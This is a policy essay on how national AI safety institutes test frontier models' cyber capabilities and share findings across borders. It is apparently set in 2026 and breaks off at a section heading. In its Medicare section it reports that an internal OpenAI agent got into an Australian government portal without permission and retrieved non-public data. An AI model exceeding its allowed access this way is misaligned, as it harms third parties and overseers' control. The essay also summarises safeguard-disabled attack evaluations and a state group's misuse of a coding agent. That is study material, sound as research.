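# How AI safety institutes in different countries share information about frontier AI capabilities, and what classified exchange, aviation, nuclear and medical regulation can teach them

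## What do AI safety institutes learn that other governments do not know?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom founded its institute in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies, including France and Japan. The institutes focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and let some of the institutes test them before releasing them to the public.

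Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers predate that change and use the older initials.

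Britain provides most of the testing money, although most of the companies are American. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July, however, reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Its first director of 2026 served for only days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

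Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can demand information, set binding rules or punish those who break them. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where a US federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute only does the testing. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but declined to rule out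 legislation.

### From a threat to a judgement about risk

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers start with a threat, such as someone using a model to break into a company's network or a novice getting a model's help with a chemical weapon. They then need a task that can safely stand in for that threat. Some tasks are just questions. DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with CAISI and unveiled in October 2026, consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and the best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But many frontier models now work as agents, which operate software and carry out long chains of actions by themselves, and a list of questions can't test how well they do this.

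AISI published its test of three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it. To model an attacker taking over a well-defended company, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional firm with sensitive research to protect. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its architecture. Each model started on one machine with a network connection and no login details. It had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the administrator of the research systems. AISI gave it only that objective and planted no route for it to find.

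Institutes also learn about elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and let the models run for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Scoring was easy in this case because a model either recovered the hash or didn't. Both Astra models recovered it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

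A test score alone does not settle how serious the risk is. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Drawing such broad advice from a narrow test required knowledge of how British organisations run their networks.

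### What a bare score is worth

Suppose another government received only one line about all this: "OpenAI's model broke into a hardened network." It could do very little with it.

Another government would first need to know which model was tested. The success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra, so a finding about "OpenAI's model" could be too high or too low depending on the month.

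Another government would also need to know how much effort went into the test. If AISI had stopped every attempt after 20 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been failures, because its median running time was 42.6 hours, and the same model would have looked far less dangerous. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests risk understating what models can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Even a single test can produce numbers that seem to disagree. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours, while the median was 15.4 hours. The lower figure is presumably its fastest run, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would not know to ask about the difference.

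Whether the safeguards were on during a test matters just as much. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top. AISI tested without these safeguards, so its result describes what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get out of it. Measuring both takes separate tests, which is why AISI asked in 2024 for a "helpful only" version of each model (one without the training to refuse), a way to switch safeguards on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The LessWrong post *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reproduces the list.

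Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a result overstates or understates what a model can do. AISI called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it could all produce better results. But the test network was in some ways easier to attack than a real target. Nobody was defending it, one of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. I don't think these two sets of caveats cancel out.

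The result establishes a minimum for the models' skill, but not for the danger they pose to any particular network. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make results informative outside the settings of the test.

### Access before release

An institute can test a model before its release only if the developer provides it. CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that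 were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the US government can take part.

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Microsoft signed one in 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also submit models to AISI, but it gives the British terms only for Microsoft. Those terms cover joint research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and how well safeguards work. Developers give AISI this access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI went 17 days without its usual access.

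The developers expect confidentiality in return, because a tester may see unreleased products, unfixed weaknesses and details of a company's internal systems. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, describes a conflict between evaluators, who need enough access to a system and enough information about it, and owners of proprietary models, who want to restrict both. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

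Developers can share confidential information without getting a veto over what is published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, access to nonpublic information and let it publish its report without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR still left out some supporting context and did not mark each omission. It is harder to tell how much control the government agreements give developers over publication. In August 2026 Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements.

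### Four things that could cross a border

When governments talk about "sharing information" on frontier models, they may mean access to the model, the test, its result or the interpretation of that result. Different governments hold each of these.

Access is the scarcest resource. The agreements above give it to the United States and the United Kingdom, and the law guarantees it to the EU's AI Office. Governments without such an agreement or law generally wait for a model's release and then use the public version, with the safeguards on. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters.

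Tests are easier to obtain, at least in part. AISI releases Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free, and several other national institutes use it. AISI says it released more of its tools in June 2026. The software does not include the hardest tasks, so a government can have it and still lack them. Withholding these tasks makes sense because models learn from widely distributed tests, and a published question soon measures memory instead of ability. Scale AI withheld DualChem's data for this reason.

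The two leading institutes now differ in whether they publish their results. AISI published Zero Energy within months of the models' appearance, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of testing. CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 on the administration's orders, Transformer reported, although Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said that it was expected to keep testing internally. So the government with the most developers in its country now holds results that the public, and any ally without a private channel, cannot read. The remaining public information comes largely from the developers themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, and found that the developers had run 68% of the evaluations in-house.

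The same result can mean different things in different countries. The NCSC could say what Zero Energy meant for British organisations because it knows their defences. Another government with a capable cyber agency could use a detailed result to work out what it meant for its own organisations. A government without such an agency might need the NCSC's interpretation more than the numbers, though that interpretation assumes British networks.

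Many governments have no AI safety institute, no agreement with a developer and no specialists to read a technical report. Before a model's release, they have none of the information that institutes get unless another government or the developer chooses to share some of it.

### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

A foreign government might not need to know much about what testers found if developers reliably fixed it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that they do. The study collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards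 of developers' own safety frameworks. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly credited the finding. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding government action in one case.

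A developer that repairs a flaw quietly, or without naming who found it, counts as silent, so the 86% does not measure how often companies do nothing. The sample also consists of published reports, while institutes share much of their pre-release work with developers privately, when flaws are easiest to fix. There is some evidence that this private sharing works. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. It mentions none found by CAISI.

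If a developer fixes a weakness without announcing it, a government that doesn't see the institutes' private findings can't tell that anything has changed. It may read that a model had a dangerous weakness in March without knowing whether the version its hospitals and banks use in June still has it. To find out, it would have to repeat the test on that version, knowing which safeguards were active.

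## How can a capability gained in one country create risk in another?

A dangerous model can do harm outside the country that built it, so a government that never sees the institutes' private findings has reason to worry. People in other countries can use the model, it can attack software that every country runs, and within months another developer may release something similar for anyone to download. These routes differ a good deal in speed, and the speed determines how long a foreign government has to prepare.

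### Misuse of a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet, so a person in one country can use a model hosted in a second country to attack a third. Anthropic described such a case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

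Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), warned in October 2026 that state-backed hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack at greater scale. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). That rise can't be attributed to hosted models, or even to AI, because victims usually can't see what model was behind an attack.

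A developer can do more about this route than about any of the others, because it can monitor what customers do, ban them, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Governments abroad depend on the developer to take these steps.

### Software that every country runs

The same browsers and operating systems run all over the world, so an attack that works on them in one country will usually work in another. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The test gives an AI model a vulnerability to exploit by writing code that takes advantage of it. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

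In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, while the most cyber-capable models in the comparison did so on 20 on average. ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability, so it measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw rather than find a new one. Known flaws do the most damage in places that are slow to install updates.

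The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also warned in a joint statement in June 2026 that AI is shrinking the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation, Cyber Daily reported.

When Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some people think the alarm is overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their arguments, one of which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it is weaker evidence that the alarm is overdone, because it means that two companies had the capability.

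### A network attack in 32 steps

An attack on an organisation can take dozens of steps across many machines, and exploiting one flaw is only part of it. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test models on the whole sequence. The network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

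Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the increase could be partly luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed it. Both versions had the same name, so even a finding that names the model can go out of date within weeks.

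Neither result shows that a model can break into a well-defended organisation. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI had also built in a route for the attack and given the models initial access. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. These caveats should reassure a country with well-defended networks more than one whose ministries run on old, unpatched machines.

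### Open weights, theft and imitation

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall an open-weight one once people have downloaded it. They can remove its safeguards, share copies and run it where nobody can monitor them. So it matters a great deal to defenders abroad how soon open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, whose weights developers keep private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. For cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range reflects two comparisons in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short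 tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but in the 32-step attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few simulated networks to test on.

The true lag may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. With that correction, Epoch AI's four-month estimate would become nearly eight months. The correction may not apply to AISI's figure, which comes from AISI's own tasks.

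AISI also warned that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By July, Kimi K3 had partly caught up. It completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it averaged 17 steps, which puts it close to Opus 4.6 and about five months behind, and it hadn't caught up at all on the hardest level of ExploitBench. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reported mixed results. Kimi K3 solved some long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were still clearly better.

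Attackers' tools keep getting better even if the lag between closed and open-weight models stays constant. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. A lag of four to seven months is roughly one doubling, so this autumn's open-weight model can do about what the best closed model could do in the spring. It may also be much cheaper. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

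Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model as freely as if it had been openly released, but no public announcement would show when they got it. The average lag between closed and open models doesn't help predict when that might happen.

Imitation is slower and less complete. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness on exploits. This is plausible because public versions of the leading models refuse many requests for exploits, which leaves few examples to copy. If so, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of the capability, but this is a guess about how one company trained its model.

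### An agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent can also do harm abroad when nobody has asked it to. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, got into an Australian government statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI and the Australian government both said they had found no evidence that it had accessed personal information.

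Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show how the news passed from person to person. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out. The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
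| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the ASD and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June. He announced it on 23 September while in New York, which is why some reports, including SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), give different dates. He said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company took "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

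More than half of the delay may have passed before OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. An agreement between governments could not have shortened that part of the delay, though better monitoring by OpenAI might have. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to report the incident, and it sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half.

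The last nine days of the delay occurred within Australia. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact and concentrated on fixing the flaw. When a staffer in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief said no. The staffer suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

OpenAI had not released this model, so no foreign institute could have tested it after its release. Advance warning that such agents might work around access controls could have helped Australia prepare in general, but only OpenAI's logs could show which portal the agent had entered. Australia responded with a review. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked it to examine when AI firms must report incidents and how agencies pass the information on. CNA's *Australia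 tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that on 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations and said it would make companies report such incidents immediately and open their models for evaluation. A reporting duty could cut the 29 days, but only when the company has noticed the incident.

### Rivals who fear falling behind

A capability can create risk abroad without anyone using it. If one country's developers pull ahead, a rival government may press its own developers to move faster and test less, and the resulting models can endanger everyone.

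Competition between countries complicates the case for sharing information about capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build a very powerful AI first, each able to move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, and real governments also learn from each other's accidents.

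There is no good measurement of the effect, because a company that speeds up may be chasing customers rather than responding to a rival country. A published comparison can encourage either caution or haste. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found the Chinese model well behind the leading American ones, which might persuade American officials that they have time for more testing, or Chinese officials that they have no time for it. The two governments could use the US–China incident channel announced in September 2026 to warn each other privately about a specific danger without comparing the two countries' models.

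### How much time does a warning buy?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A simple formula shows how quickly a late warning can use it up. Start counting on the day a tester first finds a dangerous capability. Let T be the number of days until attackers obtain it, D the delay before another country hears about it, and P the number of days that country then needs to prepare. The country is exposed for

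Exposure = max(0, D + P − T) days.

Suppose attackers need 120 days to gain the capability and the country needs 90 to prepare. These figures are illustrative, though 120 days is close to the shorter estimates of the open-weight lag. A warning after 30 days leaves just enough time, because 30 + 90 = 120. A warning after 75 days leaves the country exposed for 45 days. If the warning took 83 days, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did, the country would be exposed for 53 days.

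If P is 90 days, the longest harmless delay is T − 90 days. AISI's figure of four to seven months for the open-weight lag, or about 120 to 210 days, would allow a delay of 30 to 120 days. A warning might therefore be needed within a month or be able to wait for four, depending on how far open-weight models actually lag.

If attackers instead have the capability from the first day, as they might through a hosted model or a theft, T is zero and the exposure is D + P. A 30-day delay then gives 120 days of exposure, a 75-day delay gives 165, and an instant warning still leaves 90. Faster sharing helps, but the country can remove those remaining 90 days only by preparing before anybody finds the capability.

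T varies between attackers. A foreign intelligence service may get a capability months before an ordinary criminal does. P depends partly on the warning, because a report that identifies the weak systems saves the recipient from having to look for them. The formula measures days of exposure rather than damage, so a short exposure of a power grid might be worse than a long exposure of a statistics website.

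### Four reasons for international action

Such spillovers are the most obvious reason for governments to act together, but not the only one. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) proposes four reasons for governing an issue internationally and finds a strong case for doing so with model evaluations and incident monitoring.

- **Cross-border externalities** are costs that one country's activity imposes on people elsewhere. The Medicare case is an example, since an American company's training or research practices created a problem that Australians had to fix.
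- **Interoperability** means that different countries' rules and methods work together. AISI and CAISI could report a single result for Kimi K3 because they agreed on the tests. Two results from different tests with different token limits might have been impossible to compare.
- **Uneven capacity** means that some governments have the staff, money and access to assess a model and others do not.
- **Regulatory arbitrage** occurs when a company avoids strict rules by operating under laxer ones elsewhere. Users can do something similar. Strict safeguards on American hosted models do less good if attackers can switch to an open-weight model from another country, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the institutes' tests.

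Externalities and uneven capacity are the most direct reasons to share findings, because one government has information that would also help another country, whose government can't produce it alone. Regulatory arbitrage is more a reason for common rules, because telling a country about a loophole does not close it.

### Defenders gain too

The skills that let a model attack a network can also help the network's owner find and fix its weaknesses first. AISI says that AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers, and that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Defence can cross borders too. If a developer in California uses a model to find and repair a flaw in a browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries whose governments don't know about the model.

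This reply is strongest for widely used software whose maker issues updates and whose customers install them. It is much weaker for a hospital that depends on a program whose maker went out of business ten years ago. Publishing an update can also reveal the flaw to attackers, so people who install it late may be worse off for a while. Defenders also need access to the best models to gain the full advantage, and the limits the United States placed on foreign access in 2026 made that less certain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accepts that AI can greatly improve security but tells organisations not to treat it as a replacement for basic security measures.

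None of this shows whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run. But even if defenders eventually do, attackers can harm a country in the months before it adopts a capability they already use.

### Countries that can't act

A warning can help even a country that lacks experts or money, because much of the useful response is fairly ordinary work. The Five Eyes agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install updates faster, deal with outdated technology, restrict access and rehearse for incidents. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* gives similar advice and suggests isolating old systems that can't be replaced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* asks boards to accept occasional brief outages of internet-facing services for urgent repairs.

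Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The department's *Policy Advisory* is mainly about known vulnerabilities, old systems and poor security habits.

A country usually doesn't need a secret report about the latest model to follow general advice such as installing updates and replacing old machines. General warnings can still change priorities, since a minister may find money for overdue repairs after hearing that attackers will have a new capability in four months. A specific warning can do more. Services Australia took its portal offline within hours of escalating the confirmed flaw, which required a decision but no AI expertise.

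Once D + P is greater than T, each day taken off the delay takes a day off the exposure, even for a country that needs a year to prepare. The objection does hold for a country that would never prepare, which would need money, engineers or somebody else's protection before an earlier warning could help it.

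## Which findings are worth sharing, and which are dangerous to share?

A warning must contain enough detail to act on, and some of that detail could also help an attacker. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads. Evaluation results can also contain commercial secrets. Some information poses only one of these problems, such as a developer's release date, which is useful to competitors but not to hackers, or an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's software, which is useful to hackers but not to competitors.

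### Two tests and three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to tell the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). This group of AI safety institutes was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

Thurnherr starts by asking whether sharing a piece of information would do any good, by building trust between institutes, adding to their capacity or helping them agree. If it would, there are two tests:

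1. Does the information include anything sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case, according to their own countries' priorities.

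| Thurnherr's tier | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute; evaluation standards; risk management standards; software for running evaluations, such as AISI's Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Preliminary research on safety and evaluation; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and capability forecasts; results of pre-release tests, if shared after release; results of post-release tests |
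| "High Trust": don't share with the Network by default | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of pre-release tests, if shared before release; pre-release access to models; model weights, private datasets and other proprietary information |

The "No Brainers" would help a foreign institute run its own tests, but almost all the information about what a particular model can do is in the other two tiers.

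The framework is not well suited to urgent warnings because the benefit of sharing counts only at the start. The two tests that follow cover only risk, so a finding that could protect a power grid can end up in the same tier as model weights. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that later research should split them up, since results on some topics may be much more sensitive than results on others.

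The value and risk of sharing a report on a cyber incident depend on who receives it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send complete reports of breaches and leaked model weights to governments, other developers and independent experts. Thurnherr would not share detailed reports with the Network, because they might reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model. Other developers can use such reports to protect their own weights, but most members of the Network have no weights to protect. News of a theft could still help them prepare for misuse of the stolen model.

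### Why the release date matters

Suppose AISI tests a model in March and the developer releases it in May. The same result is "High Trust" in April and "Gray Area" in June. Before the release, competitors would learn from it how good the next product is, and a rival government might use it to catch up. After the release, competitors can test the model themselves, so they learn much less from the result. Thurnherr still wouldn't share it by default, because passing on a detailed result without the developer's agreement could damage the institute's relationship with the developer.

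The warning loses value while the institute waits, because attackers may be able to use the model from the day of its release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Waiting until release to share results uses up part of that period.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) therefore proposes that institutes alert each other before a model is released, provided that the recipient can keep the information secure. They would start with "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. The closer a skill is to the dangerous capability, the more strictly institutes would protect the finding. This could warn other countries early, while the information is still fairly harmless, but only if dangerous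 capabilities develop in an order that researchers can predict.

A model may also have no single release date. Anthropic at first gave only approved organisations access to Mythos Preview (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). AISI published its results while the public still couldn't use the model. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so AISI revealed little by confirming it. Whether a finding is safe to share may depend more on what the developer has already disclosed than on whether the model is publicly available.

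### What developers know before training

A developer knows a good deal about a model before there is anything for an institute to test. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models throughout development, including before and during training as appropriate. They also promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that they couldn't publish.

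Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests what companies could disclose before they start training a frontier model:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected amount of computation;
- a description of the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences;
- the expected capabilities, and whether they will approach any risk threshold;
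- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing clusters;
- the physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Companies may consider the dates, computation, data and expected capabilities commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to estimate costs, performance or release dates. Belfield thinks publishing them would bring substantial benefits but doesn't settle whether these outweigh the drawbacks. The security measures are easier to disclose in part, because a company could say publicly that they meet its commitments and tell its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. It could probably publish the testing arrangements in full, because companies usually disclose them after training anyway.

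Governments could also check these disclosures against each other. More computation and data should generally produce a more capable model, so a company that reported a huge training run but modest expected capabilities would need to explain the mismatch. Belfield argues that the extra work would be small because companies already have all of this information.

A forecast made before training would appeal to other countries mainly because it could give them more time. A country could start preparing early enough to avoid some or all of the exposure, whereas even an instant warning can come too late if attackers have the capability from the first day. But forecasts can be wrong, and Belfield notes that models sometimes surprise their developers during training. A foreign government would also get only the public part of the forecast unless the company or its home government shared the rest.

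Companies have promised much less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks for information sharing because of its vague language. The policy is to tell governments about a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but the developer says only that it "may" include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk.

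### What competitors tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** are problems that could make a model unsafe or insecure. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.
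- **Threats** are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. Members can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyber attacks.

The last category covers the same dangers that AI safety institutes test for, but no government is a party to the agreement. Members may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum also set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law.

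So developers have agreed to tell their competitors some things that Thurnherr would keep from most allied governments. Sharing jailbreaks makes sense, because one that works on Anthropic's model may also work on Google's, and Google can fix its own model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer, but it gives no details that an outsider could check. There is better evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models through distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported this in April 2026, and OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. But all three companies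 lose money when someone copies their models, so we can't infer from their cooperation whether a company would share a finding that might delay its own product.

### One finding in six layers

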